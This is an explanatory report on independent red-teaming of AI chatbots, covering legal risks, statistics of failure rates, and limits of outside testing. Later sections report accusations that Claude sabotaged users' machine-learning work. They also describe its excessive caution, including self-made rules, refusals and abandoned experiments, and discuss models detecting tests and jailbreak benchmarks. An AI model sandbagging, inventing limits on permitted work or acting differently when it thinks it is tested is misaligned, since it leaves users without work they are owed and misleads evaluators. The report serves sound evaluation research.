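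Red teams often pretend to be someone else, which can raise questions of fraud. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) found that many research methods, including audits of AI systems and attacks on them, use false identities or false information. They argue that researchers have much less guidance on fraud than on the CFAA or the DMCA.

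Fraud generally requires a lie that matters, told to obtain money or something else of value. A tester who falsely types that she is thirteen has lied only to a chatbot and gained only the answer she wanted to study. Giving the vendor a false date of birth to open an account is riskier because it deceives the company into providing a service. It would be worse to claim to be a student to get free credits, or to pass an identity check with someone else's documents. Xiao and colleagues say fraud law is especially important for research involving legal identification.

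For now, this risk is inferred by analogy. The paper identifies research methods that could fall under anti-fraud laws, but it doesn't show that prosecutors have used those laws against AI testers.

### Defamation

Testers can face a defamation claim over what they publish, even if they broke no term and entered no system. In the US, the vendor would have to show that a tester made a false statement of fact that harmed the vendor's reputation. Park and Albert think security findings are probably a matter of public concern, in which case the vendor would also have to show that the tester knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

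Truth is a complete defense to a defamation claim, so careful wording protects a red team. In the invented diet study, the group could safely report that 60 of 400 answers failed, along with its prompts and dates. Saying that the chatbot gives dangerous diets to 15 percent of teenagers would be riskier. Claims about motive are also risky. Writing that a company "ignored" a flaw implies that it knew about the flaw and chose to do nothing, and the group might not have evidence of either.

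Some US states have laws that let defendants get abusive lawsuits over public speech dismissed early, and these laws sometimes require the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. The laws vary by state, and a group that publishes internationally may be sued in a country with different rules.

### What legal risk does to researchers

The best evidence on how these laws affect research comes from interviews. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the UK or the US, and 8 professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026 and totalled 54 hours.

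The study covers computer science research in general, and much of it concerns people who look for weaknesses in ordinary software or collect data from online platforms. Its findings are still relevant to AI red teams, who use some of the same methods and sign similar contracts, but the findings don't show how often AI vendors threaten anyone.

According to *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, a summary of the study by Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), researchers named contract law far more often than any other source of risk. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Contract damages are usually small, but a researcher can hardly study a commercial service without accepting its terms, and some terms restrict reporting results as well as testing.

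Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research because of legal risk. Others found security flaws and told nobody, which Pisaniello and colleagues call "stockpiling". Those researchers then became targets for people who wanted to buy the flaws. One said they had turned down a stranger's offer that was large enough to change their family's lives.

An AI red team could also end up with a stockpile of unreported jailbreaks. A tester who is afraid to report a reliable jailbreak leaves the flaw open and has something that other people might want. No one knows how often this happens with AI, because testers who keep quiet leave no record.

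Legal threats did harm even when they had little basis in law and the company never acted on them. One researcher lost weight after receiving threats over work done in graduate school, and another participant spent many months in prison. Others continued despite the risk, often because they saw their research as a public service.

Lawyers helped, particularly when they worked for the researcher personally. One participant said that vendors often backed down as soon as a lawyer appeared. Experiences with university lawyers were more negative than positive, and one participant warned that these lawyers are there to protect the university. People who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Campaign groups and unaffiliated researchers may have no institution to call on.

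Park and Thomas chose people who had already run into trouble, so their study can't be used to estimate what share of researchers do. It also relies on those people's own accounts, which Park and Thomas kept anonymous. The study is strong evidence that legal risk has stopped some useful research, but it doesn't measure how much.

### Child sexual abuse material

For most subjects, a tester can choose to break the vendor's terms and accept the consequences. But creating or possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime, so the law limits what anyone may test, including the vendor's own staff, regardless of the vendor's permission. Longpre and colleagues point out that a company can promise not to sue researchers but can't protect them from criminal liability.

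AI-generated child sexual abuse material is generally illegal in the US, with some nuances. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that there are no federal protections for companies or researchers who want to test whether a model will produce it. The trouble is that a test would create illegal material exactly when it found a flaw. Writers on AI flaw reporting call this a strict liability problem, meaning that a good research purpose may be no defense. (Lawyers usually reserve the term for offenses that require no guilty state of mind.)

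A state can exempt adversarial testing from its own law on possessing child sexual abuse material, as Arkansas has, but the exemption doesn't protect a tester from the stricter federal statutes. According to Mithani, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only group the federal government has authorized to handle the material.

Even specialist organizations limit their red teaming because of legal risk. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, relies on outside partners who may lawfully store and review child sexual exploitation material, which slows its work. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Anthropic said its in-house experts do test for such material, but didn't say how. These accounts are evidence that the law deters testing, though Mithani doesn't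 mention any prosecution of a good-faith tester.

Testers can use a proxy task, but it leaves uncertainty. Thorn suggests that a model can produce abuse images if it can depict both children and adult nudity, since it could combine the two. It is less safe to infer that a model can't produce abuse images because it fails to depict one or the other. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues removed about 94 percent of the images of a concept, such as children, from a model's training data. In preliminary results, the model could still produce a harmless combined image, a child wearing glasses. Developers therefore can't assume that filtering the training data has removed the danger, and the law stops them from checking directly.

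### The UK's authorized testers

The UK has chosen to let selected people test for such material. Companies there had been in much the same position as American ones. Hanson (2025), the responsible Home Office minister, wrote in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to a fellow peer, that the law blocked companies from testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

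The new law lets the Secretary of State create a "technology testing defence" by regulation. An authorized person could then test whether someone had built or adapted a system to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used to create it, without committing the offenses the defense covers. The scheme extends to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images and applies across the UK.

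According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Secretary of State would decide whom to authorize, and could attach conditions to an authorization, suspend it or withdraw it. Testers might have to pay fees to cover the cost of approving and monitoring them. The regulations could also make it a crime to break the conditions, punishable by at most a fine. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but not each authorization.

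The UK government announced the plan in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Its examples of the bodies it had in mind were AI developers and child protection organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online. The memorandum doesn't restrict the scheme to vendors or their partners, so an independent group could in principle receive an authorization. But the group would need the authorization before it started testing, even if its intentions were good.

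The defense concerns criminal offenses, and the memorandum does not require vendors to cooperate. A group authorized by the state could presumably still lose its account for breaking the vendor's terms of service.

A tester also can't rely on the new defense until regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorized that tester. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet published in May, describes the defense as a power to permit "relevant organisations" to do this work. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that parts of the Act still depend on later regulations. The Act also creates an offense of possessing or supplying AI models optimized to make abuse images. In July 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) in the official online statute book still marked that offense as "prospective" for England and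 Wales, meaning not yet in force.

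## What can be measured from outside, and what cannot?

A tester who accepts the contractual and legal risks still has only an ordinary account. She sees her prompts, the product's responses, and any notices the vendor displays. From these she can prove that the product fails in a particular way, but not that it is safe, and she often can't tell why it behaved as it did.

### What an account hides

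Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe vendors' reasons for keeping most of a system private. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, are expensive to produce, so vendors guard them against theft. Vendors may also withhold the training data, the procedure for generating answers, and the details of their safeguards, since someone who knew how a guardrail worked could get around it more easily. Bucknall and colleagues reason from vendors' incentives and didn't survey what each company discloses.

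Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but customers may see only a summary of it or nothing. They don't see the filters' decisions unless the vendor reports them, and they never see the logs of other people's conversations.

Bucknall and colleagues are particularly worried that a vendor could show evaluators one version and customers another, since the version that sells best may not be the one that scores best in an audit. An unapproved study mostly avoids this problem because the tester uses the same product as other customers. But she still needs to know whether the product changes during the study. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which needn't reveal anything about how the model works. For red-teaming, the identifier would have to cover the filters as well as the model.

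The vendor can see every prompt researchers send to its computers, and if test questions end up in training data, a later good score means much less. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users had to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the ARC Prize Foundation refused to expose its private reasoning puzzles on those terms and didn't run its verified tests. A red team that hopes to repeat a study next year has the same problem, because by then the vendor might have fixed the model's responses to the original prompts without fixing the underlying flaw.

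### Why one failure counts for more than 300 refusals

A single harmful answer proves that the product can produce one, at least on that date and with those settings. The tester needs a trustworthy record of the answer but no knowledge of the model's internals. A refusal proves much less, because the same question might get a harmful answer on the next attempt or with slightly different wording.

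Some arithmetic shows how much a run of refusals is worth. Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of failure, meaning that the product gives the harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 300 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which 300 attempts would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of this bound.

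A clean run of 300 trials would have been unlikely if the true rate were above 1%, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. Ruling out a flaw that appears once in 10,000 answers would take about 30,000 clean trials, which is a lot for a group to type by hand. If the product answered such questions a million times, a flaw that rare would still produce about 100 harmful answers.

The bound also looks less comforting from the attacker's side. The probability of at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is

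1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A product could therefore have a fair chance of passing a test of about 100 prompts even though a persistent user would probably get the harmful answer within an afternoon. For a flaw that matters even if it happens once, the chance of success within a realistic number of tries is more useful than the rate per attempt, which is all that some studies report.

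Both calculations apply only to the kind of prompts the testers tried. Three hundred polite questions in English are poor evidence of how the model responds when someone asks in Zulu or spends an hour working up to the request.

### When the trials aren't independent

Red-team studies often violate the independence assumption by repeating prompts. Suppose the 300 clean trials came from 30 prompts, each sent ten times, and the product nearly always treats a given prompt the same way. The testers then have closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the upper bound rises from about 1% to about 9.5%.

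The same thing can happen in the invented diet study, where 60 of 400 answers failed. If all 400 trials were independent, the usual rough formula would give a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 18.5% around the measured 15%. But the group sent 40 prompts ten times each, so all 60 failures could have come from six prompts that failed every time. Treating each prompt as one trial widens the interval to roughly 4% to 26%.

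Real studies usually fall between these extremes. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree). With 400 trials, ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the group has the equivalent of about 73 independent trials. If it can afford only 400, it would learn more about the average failure rate from 400 different prompts than from 40 repeated ones. Repeats are still useful for finding out whether a particular prompt fails reliably.

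The chance of success can also be higher or lower than 63% if the attempts aren't independent. Repeating a request that the product always refuses will never succeed, even if one prompt in a hundred would work. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. Attempts from the same account can also affect each other, for instance if the product remembers earlier conversations or the vendor tightens its monitoring after a few suspicious questions.

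Vendors could reduce the number of queries that some of these measurements require. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator who can see those probabilities doesn't need to ask the same question repeatedly to estimate an average. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues credited OpenAI with providing partial access, limited to the few most likely tokens. The probabilities are most useful when the answer is a single word, and less useful for longer answers such as a diet plan, where the harm may not appear until the third paragraph.

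### A small grading error can swamp a rare flaw

A person or a program also has to decide which answers count as failures. Automated graders are cheap, but their errors matter more as failures get rarer.

Suppose a product gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and a grader catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In 1,000 answers, the grader catches 18 of the 20 harmful ones and also flags 49 of the 980 safe ones. The study therefore reports 67 failures, nearly three-quarters of which are false alarms. The reported rate of 6.7% is more than three times the true rate.

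In general, if *s* is the share of real failures that the grader catches and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and the tester can work backwards:

*p* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the right values, this recovers the true rate: (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. But a small error in the grader's false-positive rate changes the result substantially. If the group believed that its grader wrongly flagged 4% of safe answers, it would estimate a rate of 3.1%, and if it believed 6%, it would estimate 0.8%. An error rate from someone else's study, measured on other kinds of answers, isn't good enough for this correction.

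When failures are rare, the simplest remedy is for a person to reread every flagged answer. In this example, that person would reread 67 answers and, if they judged them correctly, the reported rate would fall to 1.8%. Finding the two failures that the grader missed would also require reading a sample of the unflagged answers. When failures are common, the grader's errors distort the reported rate much less. At a true rate of 15%, the same grader would report about 17.8%.

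### Did the model refuse, or did something else?

Even with perfect grading, a tester usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, a filter or the interface. If it came from the model, there is some reason to expect similar behavior in other products built on that model, but if it came from a filter, the result applies only where that filter runs. To fix a failure, a vendor also needs to know which part let it through.

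Outside testing can be complicated even when the vendor explains how its system works, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but adds filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on the two models, Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The standard API blocks flagged requests and returns a refusal category, unless the developer has opted in to the fallback. Some other interfaces switch models automatically and record the change as an event in the session.

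That is more information than outsiders often get, but professional testers still had trouble. In the coding tool Claude Code, the switch between models appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the switch sometimes happened partway through a task.

Testers then had to choose how to score flagged questions. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published two sets of scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The choice made little difference to the company's overall index (75.14% against 74.92%), because few of the index's questions triggered a filter.

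Both scores for the science questions are correct, but they measure different things. A red team also has to choose which to measure. If it asks the Fable 5 app for dangerous biology and Opus 4.8 replies, the answer is good evidence about the product sold as Fable 5 but almost none about the Fable model.

A model can also behave differently in an app than through the API even without a filter. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had got worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed this by changing the standing instructions in its own chat app. Software that other companies build on the API wouldn't include those instructions, so its developers would have to write similar ones themselves.

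The tester can narrow the possibilities by sending identical prompts through both routes. If only the app refuses, something in the app is probably responsible, though random variation between runs can produce the same pattern in a small sample. She usually can't narrow the cause further without the vendor's help.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with one set of limits that users could not see. These limits applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the original wording from the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to that wording, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model.

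The answers would be less useful. Anthropic named three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up other developers who built equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Many researchers were furious anyway. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who usually disagree with each other about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

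Anthropic backed down on June 10. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic apologized for hiding the limits. It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust against probing, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms.

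That explanation seems plausible, and it describes a real conflict with outside testing. The safeguard was hard to probe because outsiders couldn't measure it. The visible replacement had a drawback, though. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong discussion, one user describes being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The user said that the work was good and that the switch would have gone unnoticed without the notification.

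For those two days, a weak answer from Fable 5 about model training could have meant that the model lacked the skill or that Anthropic had held it back. A researcher measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would have got a score that was too low, and she couldn't have detected the error from the output. She could have published the score as evidence that the model was less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was.

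The small share of affected traffic isn't much reassurance for such a researcher. If 0.03% of requests are affected, a random sample of 300 ordinary requests has only about a 9% chance of including even one. Most general tests would have missed the limits, but a study that asked only about training pipelines might have had every answer weakened. The public learned about the limits from a paragraph in Anthropic's own 319-page document, and no outside test had found them.

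### Suspicions of sabotage

The episode made later poor results harder to interpret. In late November 2026, users on X accused Claude of deliberately damaging their machine-learning projects. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes a developer known as Astropulse, who compared a model Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. He also had Gemini review his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

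Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company hadn't trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed excessive caution, saying that in long sessions Claude sometimes made up rules for itself and followed them so strictly that it refused things it could do. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, also says that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty.

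Those tests make the innocent explanation more credible, though they come from the accused party. The users' evidence is weak because one project is a small sample and two AI systems can differ in many ways besides their intentions. Confessions from the model don't help much either. Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* reports the view of Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, that AI systems readily admit to mistakes under pressure, even when their decisions were sound.

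Anthropic acknowledged limiting some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could directly accelerate AI development, this time through training. It said these changes shouldn't interfere with ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. A limit of this kind may be harder to detect than a filter, because training makes the model worse at a task without a separate decision that could be logged or trigger a notice.

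A better outside test would use matched tasks. Testers could write pairs of equally difficult programming problems, one on a restricted subject and one on an unrestricted subject, and run both on several vendors' products. If Claude did unusually badly on the restricted problems and its rivals didn't, that would be decent evidence of a targeted weakness, though it wouldn't show whether Anthropic intended it. Arbus asked affected users to send their session identifiers so that the company could investigate, which suggests that the company holds the decisive records.

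### Products that change during a study

A study can also go wrong if the product changes partway through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. The model still had the same name, so Anthropic had most likely adjusted a filter.

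Earlier in the year, according to Goldman, Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, and developers had made a related complaint that the tool got worse. Anthropic later pulled Fable 5 from circulation, which would have ended any study of it still in progress.

Testers can account for changes more easily when the vendor announces them. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the new version would allow some work on finding software vulnerabilities. A tester who read that would know not to attribute differences in cybersecurity refusals between the versions to the model alone.

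To catch an unannounced change, testers can send the same control prompts at the start, middle and end of a study. This works for large changes. With 50 control prompts each time, a jump in the failure rate from 10% to 30% would probably stand out, but a rise from 10% to 15% would usually be hard to tell from random variation. Testers should also run the conditions they want to compare on the same days. If a group tests English in March and Spanish in April, it may mistake the effect of an April update for a difference between the languages.

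### Models that can detect a test

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness (signs that the model had recognized a test) were "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic could look for unspoken signs in the model's internal activity, but outside researchers can see only the text it produces.

A model that recognizes a test may still answer as it normally would. It might also be more careful because it treats the prompt as an exam, or less careful because it treats the scenario as make-believe. Refusals in an artificial test are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. A harmful answer is still harmful, but ordinary users may not get it as often as testers do.

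Unaffiliated researchers have a modest advantage in making tests look like ordinary use, because they use normal accounts and can write prompts that sound like real people. They lose some of it if they send 400 tidy questions in an hour or borrow wording from a famous benchmark. Researchers can check whether presentation matters by asking for the same thing in a natural style and in an exam-like style. A difference in the responses shows that it does, but doesn't prove that the model recognized a test, because the wording changed too.

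### Why a test rate isn't a rate of harm

Even a precise failure rate applies only to the prompts the testers used, and users send different ones. Suppose half of the diet group's prompts were blunt requests, on which the model failed 5% of the time, and half used slang from online eating disorder communities, on which it failed 25% of the time. The group would report a failure rate of 15%, but the rate for users would depend on their own mix of prompts.

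If nine in ten real thirteen-year-olds who ask about this use the blunt wording and the rest use the slang, their rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If those shares are reversed, it is 23%. The product behaves the same way in both cases, but the mix of questions differs, and the vendor has the records of that mix. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that the public knew little about how and where people used these systems.

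Researchers could ask users to donate their chat histories, but people who volunteer may not be typical, and those with the most disturbing conversations may be the least willing to share them. The vendor's records are also incomplete, since it may not know which users are thirteen and rarely learns whether anyone followed a diet the model suggested.

A vendor that calls testers' prompts unrealistic has the data to show what realistic prompts look like. If it publishes none of that data, outsiders have little reason to accept its criticism.

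### What outsiders measure better

An ordinary account is the right tool for some questions, such as what an app tells a parent's daughter. A vendor's own evaluation may not answer that question, because it may use an early version of the model or one without the filters that customers encounter. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation group METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. Testing such a version can still be a sensible way to estimate the worst case.

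Outsiders are also better placed to compare vendors. Anthropic's system card took most of its figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. An independent group can give every product the same prompts in the same week and grade the answers by the same rule. It has to treat refusals and fallbacks consistently, because the way they are scored, which most readers never notice, could determine whether a product ranks second or 94th.

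Outside researchers are also well placed to test different languages and types of user. Longpre and colleagues argue that companies' safety teams may be too small and too uniform to represent everyone who uses their products, and they cite weaknesses that outside researchers found in less widely spoken languages after release. A native speaker can spot a dangerous answer or an odd refusal that a translated test would miss. Testers can also keep the request fixed and vary the apparent user, for instance by stating a different age or writing in a regional dialect. Outsiders' main advantage is their number, since vendors could run all of these tests themselves and with more data.

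The table sorts common questions by how far an outsider with an ordinary account can answer them.

| Question | From outside | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the product give this harmful answer? | Answerable | One well-documented failure is enough |
| How often does it fail on these kinds of prompts? | Answerable | Needs varied prompts and a checked grader |
| Which vendor's product fails more on the same prompts? | Answerable | Needs the same dates, grading and treatment of refusals |
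| Does it respond differently by language or apparent user type? | Answerable | Testers can hold the request fixed and vary the rest |
| Did the model, a filter or the interface refuse? | Partly answerable | Depends mostly on what the vendor reports |
| Did the product change during the study? | Partly answerable | Control prompts catch large changes |
| Is the vendor secretly weakening some answers? | Partly answerable | Matched tasks can reveal a gap but not its cause |
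| Does the model behave differently when it detects a test? | Partly answerable | Testers can vary the style of a prompt but can't see internal signals |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Partly answerable | A jailbreak shows only some of what it can do |
| Is the product safe against every possible prompt? | Unanswerable | No finite set of refusals can show this |
| How often do real users receive the harmful answer? | Unanswerable | Only the vendor has the usage records |

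## How severe a harm should an independent tester try to produce?

To prove that a product can give a harmful answer, a tester has to get one and then has to store it. Most unaffiliated researchers can sensibly stop at the mildest output that would settle their question. For example, a group that wants a vendor to fix a faulty filter can show that harmful answers get through without obtaining a working recipe for a toxin.

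Testers can limit the severity of harm in four ways. They can leave a category of harm out of the study, substitute a proxy task, stop as soon as the product starts to comply, or let it finish but keep the result away from anyone who hasn't agreed to receive it. A study can combine these methods, and each leaves out a different part of the evidence.

### One fraud study, run four ways

Suppose the invented consumer group now wants to know whether a chatbot will write messages that trick older people into sending money.

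The group could exclude the worst kinds of fraud, such as messages that impersonate a real bank, a tax office or a grandchild in trouble, and request only messages about fake prizes and unpaid parcel fees. If the chatbot writes 50 of the 200 requested messages, the group can report a 25% failure rate for prize and parcel scams. It would have learned nothing about bank impersonation, so a headline about "fraud" in general would mislead readers.

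How the group words its limits may also change the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of red-team instructions to name a risk broadly, fairly precisely or very precisely. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five open-weight models. Broad and very precise instructions produced more harmful output than those in between, and instructions that defined the harm produced less than those that didn't. With only five original sets, the definitions may not have caused the difference, and human testers may react differently. Still, a group that gives its testers a careful list of permitted harms could lower the failure rate it measures.

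Few harmless proxy tasks require the same skill as the harmful task and also give the chatbot the same reason to refuse. The group might invent a bank and ask for a message in its name. The chatbot has much the same reason to refuse as it would with a real bank, so this is a fair test of refusal, although it wouldn't trigger a filter that looks for real banks' names. The group could instead ask for a message that persuades a pensioner to book a free eye test. That would show how persuasive the chatbot is, but not whether its safeguards work, because it has no reason to refuse.

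Stopping at the first sign of compliance works best if the testers ask in stages, because if they ask for the finished message right away, they may receive all of it before they can stop. They could request an outline first and end the conversation once the chatbot provides one. They could then report how often the chatbot starts to help with fraud, but not whether the help was any good.

The first sign can also be misleading. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a response may open with a refusal and still include material that advances the harmful goal. Another may sound cooperative but be too vague to use. Their benchmark, which compares how well models resist known jailbreaks, therefore separately scores whether a response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. A tester who stops at the first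 friendly sentence learns about the response's tone but little about whether it gives practical help.

How much practical help a response gives is harder to judge than whether it is unsafe. When nine people graded the same 40 responses, their reliability score was 0.63 for practical help and 0.88 for whether the response was unsafe. By stopping early, the group gives up a measurement it might not have made well anyway.

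Finally, the group could obtain complete messages and contain their effects. It would send them from its own accounts, only to adults who had agreed to receive some deceptive messages over the next month. The links would lead to a page that counts clicks and collects nothing else. Only this version would show whether the messages fool anyone, though it would probably understate the danger because the volunteers would be expecting deception. Written consent also matters legally, since Xiao and colleagues list user studies and social engineering among the methods that can raise fraud issues.

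Containment works well for fraud because a scam message does its damage when a victim receives it. It helps less with weapon instructions, which are dangerous if anyone else obtains the file. In other cases the text itself is the harm. Maple and colleagues put hate, defamation and disclosed personal data in this group, where a response can be a violation without containing any instructions. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's home address to a tester, it has already breached the stranger's privacy, even if the transcript never leaves the tester's laptop.

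### From mild failures to severe ones

Vendors guard some categories much more heavily than others, so the mild results of a capped study often don't indicate how the product handles severe requests, which makes the study less useful. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests safeguards in partnership with companies, found that biological misuse was among the best-defended areas. AISI's testers often found it much easier to jailbreak systems on other subjects. Some safeguards, such as an extra model that monitors conversations, may cover only one category.

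AISI suggests that vendors can more easily defend a category with few innocent uses, because they can block more without hindering customers. Fraud is harder to defend against because a message that imitates a bank reads much like a real notice, and a bank may want a chatbot's help to write such notices.

Two invented products, Alder and Birch, show how far wrong a mild test can go. Each has a model that complies with some share of harmful requests and a filter that blocks some of the resulting answers. The failure rate is

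share the model complies with × share the filter lets through

Alder's filter targets only severe fraud. Birch's filter detects formulaic scams, such as fake prizes, but misses a carefully tailored message from someone posing as a relative.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model complies with, mild or severe | 10% | 25% |
| Mild answers the filter blocks | 0% | 60% |
| Severe answers the filter blocks | 95% | 0% |
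| Failure rate on mild requests | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate on severe requests | 0.5% | 25% |

If the group sent 400 mild requests to each product, it would get about 40 harmful answers from each, and no statistical analysis could tell the products apart. If it sent each 1,000 severe requests, Alder would give about 5 harmful answers and Birch about 250. A group that assumed the mild rate held for severe fraud would overestimate Alder's harmful answers twentyfold and underestimate Birch's by more than half.

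A clean result on the mild test is no safer as a guide to severe harms. If Birch's filter caught every stock scam, the group would see no failures, but the failure rate for severe harms would still be 25%. Even 300 trials without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for stock scams.

Testing at several levels of severity below the cap helps a little. If failures become rarer as the group moves from fake prizes to invented banks, the product's safeguards may respond to severity in general. But that trend could end just above the cap, where a specialized filter starts or stops working. AISI also found that coverage was uneven within categories, with some malicious requests answered without a jailbreak.

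Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models across 11 categories of harm. When asked plainly, the models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of requests about violent crime and 3.65% of requests about indiscriminate weapons, compared with 17.71% for hate. A tester who used the hate result to predict the weapons result would have predicted far too many unsafe answers.

When they disguised the same requests with known jailbreaks, the rates for the 11 categories were much closer together, ranging from 14.78% to 22.66%, with weapons at 17.85% and hate at 21.79%. They attribute this to the models having learned to detect and refuse the most severe requests, and to the jailbreaks preventing that detection. On these figures, results for a mild category predicted results for a severe one fairly well with jailbreaks but poorly without them.

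I would not lean hard on that second finding.

The benchmark's automated grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses when Maple and colleagues checked it against human judgments. Its error rate must have been lower in the main run, since otherwise the rate in every category would have been above 37.9%. But if it misread oddly formatted answers in the same way across all subjects, those errors alone could make the categories look alike. Open-weight models also lack the separate filters that a vendor can run on its own servers, so a commercial product with a dedicated weapons filter might still show a wide gap between categories.

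### A harmless virus as a proxy

Some people fear that chatbots could help an amateur build a dangerous virus, but nobody could ethically test that by asking amateurs to try. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues used a proxy instead in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

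The participants worked on five tasks that together modeled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. In the virus task, they made a non-pathogenic virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. The tasks used unrelated biological materials, so together they did not form a procedure for making anything dangerous. Nobody gave the participants a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

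The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Growing cells succeeded for 68.8% of people with chatbots and 55.3% of those without, which fell just short of significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step.

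These results are weak evidence that chatbots don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

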